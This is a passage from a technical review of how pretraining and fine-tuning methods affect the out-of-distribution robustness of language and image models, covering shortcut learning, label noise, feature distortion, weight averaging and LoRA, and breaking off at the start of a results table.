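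Up-to-date labeled examples did not cancel the effect of old pretraining text. Performance fell more steeply when the test text was newer than the pretraining text, but it also fell when the test text was older. Models pretrained on the 2022 crawl did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years. In a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, the effect of pretraining date almost vanished (0.08 points a year). Longpre and colleagues suggest that such a model lacks the capacity to learn subtle signs of when a text was written.

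The later crawls differ from the earlier ones in more than date. For example, the quality classifier rates their text lower, and they contain more characters from outside the basic English set. A steady decline in quality could make later models worse on all tests, but it would not make them better on newer ones, so the date itself must partly explain that improvement.

### Familiarity or extrapolation

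The results on PubMed and on dates both suggest that models do well on text similar to their pretraining text. If this similarity fully explains a good OOD score, the score shows only that the test text resembled the pretraining text.

If a film-review classifier does well on tweets because its pretraining data included similar text, a company has little reason to trust it on engineers' maintenance notes, which never appeared on the web. The company would have more reason to trust it if pretraining had instead given the model a general grasp of how people express approval.

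The sharpest test of the familiarity explanation comes from image models. Besides the YFCC models, Shi and colleagues tested models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, on four OOD test sets. The LAION models' effective robustness averaged about 6 points when ImageNet was the only ID test set, and zero when an ID test set drawn from LAION was added. On one OOD set, ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in the models' OOD accuracy, and the two ID accuracies together explained 98%. The LAION models' extra robustness was therefore predictable from their accuracy on images like those they had trained on.

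Shi and colleagues left language to future work. Researchers working on text have instead mostly measured directly how closely test text resembles the pretraining corpus.

### Measuring overlap in text

Similarity to the pretraining data predicts performance well when the task stays the same. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether Pythia-6.9B, a model pretrained on the Pile, could tell posts from a bicycle forum apart from posts from a theoretical computer science forum. They translated the posts into other languages and measured how much each version's word frequencies differed from those of the Pile, which is mostly English. The model did best in English, and its accuracy tended to fall as they translated more of each post.

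A comparison within English gives a similar result. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from different web corpora. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, scored 73.7%, and the model trained on DCLM, a more general web corpus, scored 70.2%. Both corpora contain 99.99% of the words in the questions, so unknown words cannot explain the difference. But the most common words in FineWeb-Edu make up 84.0% of the text of the questions, while those in DCLM make up 78.5%. The two corpora surely differ in other ways too, and this comparison covers only one task.

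Across different tasks, the relation mostly disappears. Yauney and colleagues computed six measures of similarity for the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, and compared them with scores from three models. None of the 30 correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though this correction makes moderate relations hard to detect. The measures also disagreed with one another.

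Tasks can be hard for reasons unrelated to their vocabulary. When Yauney and colleagues asked the model whether a forum post was written before or after noon, accuracy dropped to chance, though the text was about as similar to the Pile as in the previous task.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found the same split while studying when developers gain by including a domain's fine-tuning data in pretraining. In a controlled experiment that varied the overlap with Japanese text, every similarity measure correlated strongly with the size of the gain (absolute correlations above 0.85). For three real domains, music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, the measures gave different answers about which was closest to the general pretraining corpus. Only one of the six measures, the model's remaining error on the domain after fine-tuning, ranked the three domains correctly. A random ranking of three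 items is right one time in six, so one success among six measures is weak evidence for that measure.

The familiarity explanation also predicts that a model will do better on the individual questions closest to something in its pretraining corpus. Yauney and colleagues tested this on BIG-bench Lite and GLUE and found that questions the models answered correctly were no closer to their nearest document in the corpus than questions they got wrong.

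Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used a finer measure that counts all the nearby training text instead of the single nearest document. They turned every training text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and estimated how crowded the space is around each test question q:

density(q) = (1/n) × [K(x₁, q) + K(x₂, q) + … + K(xₙ, q)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training texts, and K is a function that is large when two vectors are close and shrinks toward zero as they move apart. A question has high density if the corpus contains many texts like it.

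They first checked that the measure works. They took 1,000 test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, wrote three paraphrases of each, and mixed varying numbers of these into the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the 1,000 questions rose with the number of paraphrases and rose further when they added exact copies. Density also rose and predicted the improvement in accuracy.

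Kirchenbauer and colleagues then applied their density measure to Pythia-6.9B and about 3.5 billion segments of its pretraining data, the Pile, and found a much weaker effect. Test text in denser regions had slightly lower perplexity, meaning the model predicted it a little better, but only when they estimated density from each question's 1,000 nearest neighbors. When they used a random sample of the corpus instead, the relation reversed. They concluded that, at this model size, leaked test questions probably do not invalidate benchmark scores. Perplexity does not directly measure accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about OOD scores.

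For language, familiarity from pretraining explains differences between whole languages and broad domains much better than it explains which questions a model gets right. This is some evidence against the idea that pretrained models succeed on OOD tests because they have stored near-copies of the test items. It does not rule out that a model handles medical questions because it has read a lot of medicine.

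Near-copies are also hard to find. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) searched two pretraining corpora for exact token sequences from passages used in reading experiments, which misses paraphrases. Searching by meaning would catch them, but the paper describes this as computationally infeasible for corpora of that size. Kirchenbauer and colleagues relied on a proprietary system for this kind of search.

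Collecting test text after a model's training data ends avoids exact copies but does not make the text unfamiliar. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) makes this point with models that forecast numerical series, such as electricity use and visits to Wikipedia pages. On data from after the training period, a model still had an advantage in the domain that matched its pretraining corpus. The effect was modest (a rank correlation of −0.13, where 0 means no relation) and rested on one corpus and one matching domain, so the paper treats it only as an association.

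Its warning about choosing test domains also applies to language. Researchers who add the easiest domains to obtain will tend to add widely published ones, which pretraining corpora already contain. The usual OOD sets for text are product reviews, Reddit posts and newspaper articles, all of which are easy to obtain.

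## Why pretraining does not remove shortcuts learned from biased training data

Varied pretraining text helps a model handle material missing from its labeled examples, but it helps much less when those examples teach a misleading rule. Suppose film reviewers tend to credit the director when they like a film and blame the studio when they don't. A classifier fine-tuned on their reviews may learn that a director's name signals praise. This correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. If Twitter users also complain about directors, the shortcut will fail on those tweets, even for a model that read millions of tweets in pretraining.

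Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, separate these two causes of failure. A shift is out-of-support if the new data includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training source, such as night-time photographs for a model trained on daytime ones, so the model has to extrapolate. A shift is in-support if every new input could have come from the training source and only the frequencies have changed. For example, if most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs outdoors, and the new photographs reverse the pattern, a model that learned to rely on the background will do badly. As a rule of thumb, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias in the training data.

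### The argument from logistic regression

Their argument starts from logistic regression, a very simple classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A score above zero means the positive label (y = +1) and a score below zero means the negative label (y = −1). Training looks for the weights that minimize the logistic loss, summed over all training examples:

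loss(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y × w·x))

Pretraining affects only the starting weights. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps:

new w = old w + η × Σ (p × y × x)

Here η is a small step size and p = 1 / (1 + e^(y × w·x)) is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label. Every step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, and the examples the model gets most wrong count most.

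If a feature is zero in every training input, its term in the sum is always zero, so its weight never moves from its pretrained value. For features that do vary, and that don't simply duplicate one another, the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. With a suitable step size, gradient descent reaches that point from any starting weights. (The proof assumes that a lowest point exists, which rules out training data that some set of weights classifies perfectly, because the weights would then grow forever.) The final weights are therefore

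final w = (part fixed by the training data) + (part of the starting w that the training data never touches)

To see this in numbers, take a hypothetical sentiment model with three features:

- Praise is +1 if a text has more words of praise than of complaint and −1 if it has fewer.
- Slang is 1 if the text contains "slaps", meaning "is excellent", and 0 otherwise. None of the training reviews contains it.
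- Credit is +1 if the text names the director and −1 if it names the studio.

Of 100 training reviews, praise and credit both match the label in 72, only credit matches in 18, only praise matches in 8, and neither matches in 2. Praise therefore matches the label 80% of the time and credit 90%. Every review has a value of +1 or −1 for both, but a tweet that lacks such words gets a 0.

| Feature | Pretrained model, before → after fine-tuning | Model from scratch, before → after training |
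|---|---|---|
| Praise (useful) | 1.00 → 1.39 | 0 → 1.39 |
| Slang (always zero in training) | 1.50 → 1.50 | 0 → 0 |
| Credit (spurious) | 0 → 2.20 | 0 → 2.20 |

The pretrained model gives the tweet "This film slaps" a score of 1.50, which corresponds to an 82% probability of being positive. The model trained from scratch gives it a score of 0, or a 50% probability, so pretraining has helped with extrapolation. However, both models mislabel "A wonderful film, thanks to the studio", since 1.39 − 2.20 is −0.81. If tweets contain no slang and name directors and studios equally often regardless of the writer's opinion, both models fall from 90% accuracy to 50%, because credit always outweighs praise. A model that used praise alone would be 80% accurate on both reviews and tweets, provided that words of praise are equally reliable in each. The pretrained model started with the right weight on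 credit, zero, but fine-tuning raised it to 2.20.

The outcome is different if credit and praise agree in every training review. Each step then adds the same amount to both weights, so the training data determines only their sum, and the difference between them keeps its starting value. If the two features together are right 80% of the time, the pretrained weights end at 1.19 for praise and 0.19 for credit, and the pretrained model labels the tweet about the studio correctly. The model trained from scratch ends with 0.69 on each and does no better than chance on that tweet. When a spurious correlation has no exceptions in training, a case that breaks it is out-of-support, and pretraining can affect how the model labels it. Pretraining would have made the model less accurate on such cases if the starting weights had favored credit.

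### Tests on images

Neural networks are not linear, and fine-tuning usually stops well before the weights converge, so the argument gives only an intuition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it by altering ImageNet in four ways. Their baseline was an image transformer trained from scratch on each altered dataset, so effective robustness here includes whatever pretraining contributes. They compared this baseline with two pretrained models, AugReg and CLIP (which OpenAI trained on captioned images), each fine-tuned in more than one way.

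| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label shift | 500 classes are common, 500 rare | The frequencies are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
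| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The result for spurious tint held at other strengths of the correlation, except that the pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images without their class's tint were then so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretraining helped the models learn from the few there were.

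Natural shifts usually mix both types, so the researchers split three existing test sets into images that look like ImageNet photographs and images that don't. They trained a classifier to tell each test set from ImageNet and used its probabilities to estimate how likely each image was to have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and cartoons), 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. This remained true after the researchers reweighted the images so that both groups were equally difficult for models without pretraining. The estimates for the familiar groups are rough because those groups contained only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 ImageNet-R images.

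The third set was ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs that Taori and colleagues also used. No pretrained model gained more than 1.8 points of effective robustness on it, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. The gain was small even on the 8,080 photographs that the classifier had labeled out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the new photographs are harder to classify rather than less familiar. That is plausible, but it means that an out-of-support label does not guarantee that pretraining will help.

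### Combining pretraining with less biased data

If pretraining and debiasing fix different errors, using both should work better than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on satellite images, training on those from 2002 to 2012 and testing on those from 2016 and 2017. They scored each model by its accuracy in its worst region, so a model had to do well both on later images and in regions with few training examples. To improve accuracy in those regions, they used Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a model's final layer on data in which every group counts equally.

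Pretraining and reweighting each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different photographs, and the combined model corrected most of the errors that either method corrected alone. In a second test, on small images with both a spurious tint and unfamiliar black borders, the combination had the highest accuracy on the shifted data but not the highest effective robustness.

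They also tried replacing the biased data altogether. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model that predicts hair color can use gender as a shortcut. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness when scored on its worst group. The researchers then took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a counterfactual version of each, changing only the hair color to its opposite. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. It also worked better on men than training from scratch on the same kind of data, although the 64 images included no men.

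This is the most practical result in their study, but hair color is a convenient case because the researchers knew the bias in advance and could edit hair without changing the face. Few biases in text are as easy to identify or edit out, though developers now use language models to write counterfactual examples. Debiasing doesn't always help on text either, as Yuan and colleagues found with an ensemble method.

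### Word overlap as a shortcut in language inference

The best-studied shortcut in text comes from natural language inference (NLI). In the sentence pairs people write for NLI datasets, the second sentence often follows from the first if it reuses the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learn this pattern instead of the meaning, and built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns show the number of examples in MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs.

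| Shortcut: assume the second sentence follows if it is ... | Example where it fails | MNLI examples that support it | MNLI examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the first (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
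| a complete grammatical unit of the first (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 contradicting examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, so a model could handle those 133 by learning a separate rule about "not".

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, by filling simple templates with words. A model relying on the shortcuts would get half of the pairs wrong. They trained four models on MNLI: a bag-of-words model, an LSTM-based model, a model that follows the grammatical structure of the sentence, and BERT. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. On pairs where it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with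 50% for random guessing. Crowdworkers scored 75% on pairs where the second sentence followed and 77% on pairs where it didn't, so people find the test somewhat hard but don't share the models' bias towards answering that the second sentence follows.

BERT did better than the other models on some of these pairs, but it scored 0% on those that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the necessary grammatical information from pretraining, but that MNLI contained little evidence that this information mattered for inference. This explanation closely matches the logistic-regression example, in which fine-tuning put most of the weight on the feature that best fitted the training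 labels.

The researchers then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. To check that the models had not just memorized the templates, the researchers withheld some of them from training. BERT handled some of the withheld patterns but scored 0% on passive sentences from which the second sentence did follow. The added training data still contained many passive pairs with the opposite answer, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to judge that the second sentence never follows from a passive one.

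### Learning from a few counterexamples

Larger pretrained models do better on HANS, which seems to contradict the rule of thumb. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They also used PAWS, a similar challenge for paraphrase detection in which two questions contain the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data for that task, QQP, are question pairs from Quora. All figures are accuracies in percent.

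| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base architecture, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The models in the first two rows differ only in pretraining, unlike those compared by Hendrycks and colleagues. Pretraining raised HANS accuracy by 12.6 points but lowered PAWS accuracy by 4.5, while improving in-distribution accuracy on both tasks.

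Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to a small number of counterexamples in MNLI. They found 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second sentence doesn't follow, fewer than two in every thousand training examples. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) Tu and colleagues then took all the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow, ranked them by word overlap, removed increasing numbers from the top, and fine-tuned the models again. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to random guessing and no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause this drop. RoBERTa Large held up slightly better than the others.

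The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set, or about 25,000 pairs. If so, the models learned from many pairs with partial overlap as well as the 727 with complete overlap, and "a few counterexamples" somewhat understates how many they needed.

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that pretraining helps with extrapolation. They disagree partly about what counts as extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues include learning from very rare examples, and explain the HANS gains that way. But the removal experiment limits their rule, because HANS pairs are close to out-of-support once the counterexamples are gone, yet pretraining gave almost no help. One likely reason is that predicting missing words teaches a model about grammar but not about which answer to give in an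 inference task, so BERT's starting weights contain no preference that could override the shortcut.

Models seem to need more counterexamples to do well on PAWS than QQP provides. QQP has only 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. PAWS sentences are also longer and more complex than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2. When fine-tuned directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with all the examples.

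Training time also mattered. BERT Base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the data but kept improving on HANS until around the tenth. An earlier study with a shorter training run measured 53.8% on HANS, compared with 62.5% here. Developers who stop training when the ID score levels off may stop before the model has learned the exceptions.

The researchers then tried to make better use of the existing counterexamples through multi-task learning, which trains a model on related datasets at the same time. This raised BERT Base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. RoBERTa Base improved on PAWS but not on HANS. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered BERT's PAWS accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples left it at 44.3%. The extra data therefore helped mainly by letting the model learn more from existing counterexamples,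 and only with the patterns those examples covered. About 85% of MNLI's 727 counterexamples break the lexical overlap shortcut, and BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On the subsequence part, it rose only from 52.7% to 53.1%.

These results come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and there is little evidence on whether much larger models behave differently. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) includes Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. One of its training methods is DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. With DPO, average accuracy on one instruction-following task was 40.1% at a spurious ratio of 10% and 37.1% at 90%. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points and the 3-billion-parameter model lost 1.6. Differences this small on one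 task are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that size protects a model from shortcuts.

### Random errors in the labels

Labels can also be wrong without being biased. If annotators mislabel reviews at random, no feature predicts the mistakes, so the model has no shortcut to learn from them. In the three-feature example, random errors in fewer than half of the labels would shrink the weight on praise but not make it negative.

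Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested this kind of error by flipping a share of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb and leaving the test labels unchanged. They used models from the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 30% flipped | Loss in points |
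|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9 | 88.7 | 6.2 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 | 5.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 | 11.0 |
| LSTM on word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 | 3.3 |
| LSTM on GloVe | 85.9 | 81.7 | 4.2 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 | 0.2 |

Mishra and colleagues concluded that pretrained transformers are less robust to noisy labels than older models. Their measure divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy, so, like the generalization gap, it can rate a mediocre model as robust. The average of word2vec vectors ranked as most robust, though it was mediocre with or without noise. Their summary by model type puts transformers at 80.4% accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, below LSTMs at 82.9%, but 80.4% is the score of BERT Base alone. BERT Large and RoBERTa Large remained more accurate than both LSTMs. The individual scores support a narrower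 claim, that noisy labels lowered accuracy by more points for the transformers than for the LSTMs, and that BERT Base fell behind the LSTMs as a result.

They also tried to find the flipped labels by training simple classifiers on RoBERTa's representations of the texts, expecting these classifiers to get the mislabeled examples wrong most often. But with 10% of labels flipped, mislabeled examples were about as common among texts that were easy for the classifiers as among hard ones, so filtering by difficulty could not separate the mislabeled examples from the rest.

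## How fine-tuning changes the robustness of a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can reduce robustness even when every label is correct and the training data contains no shortcut. In the logistic-regression example, the weight on slang kept its pretrained value because no review contained slang. Fine-tuning a neural network can change how it handles slang even without slang in the training data, because the network has several layers. The lower layers turn a text into features, which are numbers that summarize its useful properties, and an output layer turns the features into an answer. Developers often add a new output layer for each task, with random or zero weights, and then train all the layers together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this procedure can make a model's answers worse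 on inputs unlike the training data.

### How fine-tuning overwrites useful features

Their proof concerns a simple two-layer network. A hypothetical sentiment model with two inputs shows the idea:

score = v × (b₁ × praise + b₂ × slang)

Here b₁ and b₂ are lower-layer weights from pretraining, and v is the new output weight. Suppose pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the network weights praise and slang equally as signs of approval. Suppose also that the correct score is 2 × praise + 2 × slang, and that the training reviews contain praise but no slang.

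| Training method | b₁ | b₂ | v | Total weight on praise | Total weight on slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output layer only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All layers together | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the reviews perfectly. When all layers train together, b₁ and v both rise to produce the correct weight on praise, so v rises less than it should. (With very small training steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, which determines the final values of b₁ and v.) The slang weight b₂ doesn't change, so with v too small, the model gives slang too little weight. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features of texts like the training data but not other features, and one output layer cannot work well for both.

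Stopping early wouldn't help here, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues proved a similar result for larger linear networks at every point in training, provided that the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in ways the training inputs don't.

In experiments on ten image shifts, fine-tuning all layers gave an average accuracy of 85.1% in-distribution (ID) and 59.3% out-of-distribution (OOD), while training only the output layer gave 82.9% and 66.2%. Full fine-tuning was better OOD on only two shifts, and in both the new test set closely resembled the old one. Even when the researchers used OOD test accuracy to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% OOD, against 67.1% for training only the output layer.

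The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, so distortion may not explain the whole loss.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on question answering

For text, the broadest evidence comes from Awadalla and colleagues, who studied models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. These included models that fill in missing words (such as BERT and RoBERTa), predict the next word (such as GPT-2 and OPT), or read one text and write another (such as T5). The researchers trained some models on SQuAD and tested others zero-shot or with one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt.

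| How the researchers adapted the model | Position relative to the trend for fully fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all of SQuAD, with a new output layer | On the trend, whatever the architecture |
| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples, with a new output layer | Close to the trend |
| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples, with the model writing its answer as text | Above the trend |
| Fine-tuning with RXF or FreeLB | On the trend |
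| Zero-shot or in-context use | Well above the trend |

RXF, like FreeLB, perturbs a model's inputs during training to make the model more robust. Neither method moved models off the trend, which fits the small gains that Yuan and colleagues found with FreeLB on BOSS. Model size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. Six copies of RoBERTa Large, trained with different random starting points and data orders, had nearly the same robustness, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the pattern.

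The third row fits the feature-distortion account. A model that writes its answer as text keeps its pretrained output layer instead of learning a new one from scratch. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that this preserves some of the model's zero-shot robustness, but they didn't test why. The most robust models in that row, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were also larger than any other model they fine-tuned on few examples, so size or architecture may explain part of the advantage.

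GPT models lost effective robustness as their fine-tuning sets grew from 16 to 1,024 examples, while their SQuAD scores rose. A model can lose effective robustness without getting worse on unfamiliar text. The best fully fine-tuned model had roughly the same average out-of-distribution score as the best in-context model and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. A company that handles both Wikipedia questions and unfamiliar ones would do better with the fine-tuned model, even though its performance is less consistent.

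The exact size of the zero-shot and in-context advantage is uncertain for two reasons. The zero-shot models were not trained on SQuAD, which can inflate effective robustness, as Shi and colleagues found with images. But Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens for in-context models, which probably lowered these models' OOD scores by removing some answers from long passages. The advantage also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, which consists of *Jeopardy!* questions, only the larger in-context models kept it.

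### Training the output layer first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy has two steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained layers and train only the new output layer on the labeled examples.
2. Unfreeze the other layers and fine-tune the whole model from there.

In the two-input example, the first step sets v to 2. The model then fits the reviews exactly, so the second step changes nothing and the weight on slang stays at 2. Real pretrained features are imperfect, and the second step can improve them without large changes. On the image shifts, this method averaged 85.7% accuracy ID and 68.9% OOD, better than both full fine-tuning and training only the output layer.

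Linear probing then fine-tuning also appears to work on text. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested it with RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets, including four sentiment sets from BOSS. They report that it performed better than standard fine-tuning both in and out of distribution, and changed the features less.

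They also found a second reason the two-step method works. Training the output layer alone makes its weights much larger. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the norm of these weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 0.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.0 after the two-step method. When the output weights are large, a slight change in the features is enough to change the answer, so fine-tuning needs to alter the features less.

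The larger weights can also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points with the two-step method and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the output scores by a constant, chosen on held-out examples, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing the model's answers. The experiments used one fairly small model and only classification tasks, so they are modest evidence about larger models that write text.

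### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, start from a model that can already do the task without fine-tuning. They fine-tune a copy, then average each weight in the original with the matching weight in the copy:

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

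"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" mainly studies CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to captions. Without fine-tuning, CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five test sets with distribution shift. Training a new output layer raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%. Fine-tuning all the weights and then averaging them with the original weights beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on the shifted sets and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. On six other shifts, averaging the weights improved accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points.

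In the previous section's film-review model, fine-tuning raised the weight on praise from 1.00 to 1.39 and the weight on the shortcut, crediting the director, from 0 to 2.20. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning with α = 0.5 gives 1.19 and 1.10. Praise now outweighs credit, so accuracy on the tweets the fine-tuned model handled poorly rises from 50% to 80%, while accuracy on reviews falls from 90% to 80%. With α = 0.6, credit outweighs praise again and the benefit disappears. This simple model loses much more ID accuracy than Wortsman and colleagues' networks did, but it shows why the best α depends on the shift.

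The method suits language models that answer from a prompt better than it suits BERT with a new output layer, which cannot do the task before fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to models fine-tuned on worked reasoning problems. The averaged models were more likely to find at least one correct answer in several attempts at a competition mathematics problem. This shows that averaging can work in language models, but it does not test a change in domain or genre. Whether averaging recovers accuracy lost to natural shifts in text remains open.

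### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) seems a natural way to limit the damage, since it changes a model less freely. For each large weight matrix W, it freezes W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new W = W + s × B × A

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean it changes the model's outputs less. Tomihari and Sato showed that, in a simplified linear model, one pass of LoRA training closely resembles full fine-tuning with one part of the update rescaled.

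Awadalla and colleagues tested LoRA, prefix tuning (which trains extra vectors placed before the input) and adapters (small trainable layers inserted into the network) on question answering. None made the model noticeably more or less robust than training all the weights did.

In a more controlled recent comparison, the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA depended on the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million parameters to judge whether a user's request is safe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA on ID data. When the researchers used the same search to choose both learning rates, the two methods performed equally well on the model they tested, which reads the whole request at once. Tuning only one method can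 therefore create a difference that has little to do with low-rank training.

On ID data, all their trained models beat an 8-billion-parameter model that received only a prompt, but they did worse on two of three OOD sets. They trailed the prompted model by 8 to 23 points on requests written to evade safety rules. They also marked 27% to 66% of harmless but alarming-looking requests as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model. The prompted model was 20 times larger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The training data contained 3,363 repeated unsafe prompts, which the researchers say may have made the trained models too ready to answer "unsafe".

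*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) modifies LoRA by treating the low-rank weights as uncertain quantities instead of single numbers. It had the highest OOD accuracy of the methods compared on five of six question sets, but its largest gain over the next best method was 1.5 points, on health questions. A gain of this size matters much less than the choice between a fine-tuned and a prompted model.

### Closed models and the choice of training examples

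Developers can pay to fine-tune closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, but they control only the training examples, so they cannot train the output layer first or average the weights. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects such models and tried to repair the damage through the choice of training examples.

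They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on photograph captions, and tested it on 11 other NLI datasets. They classed the six on which GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% as hard and the other five as standard. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows for each model show two of their remedies, explained below.

| Model and training data | SNLI (ID) | Hard OOD sets | Standard OOD sets |
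|---|---|---|---|
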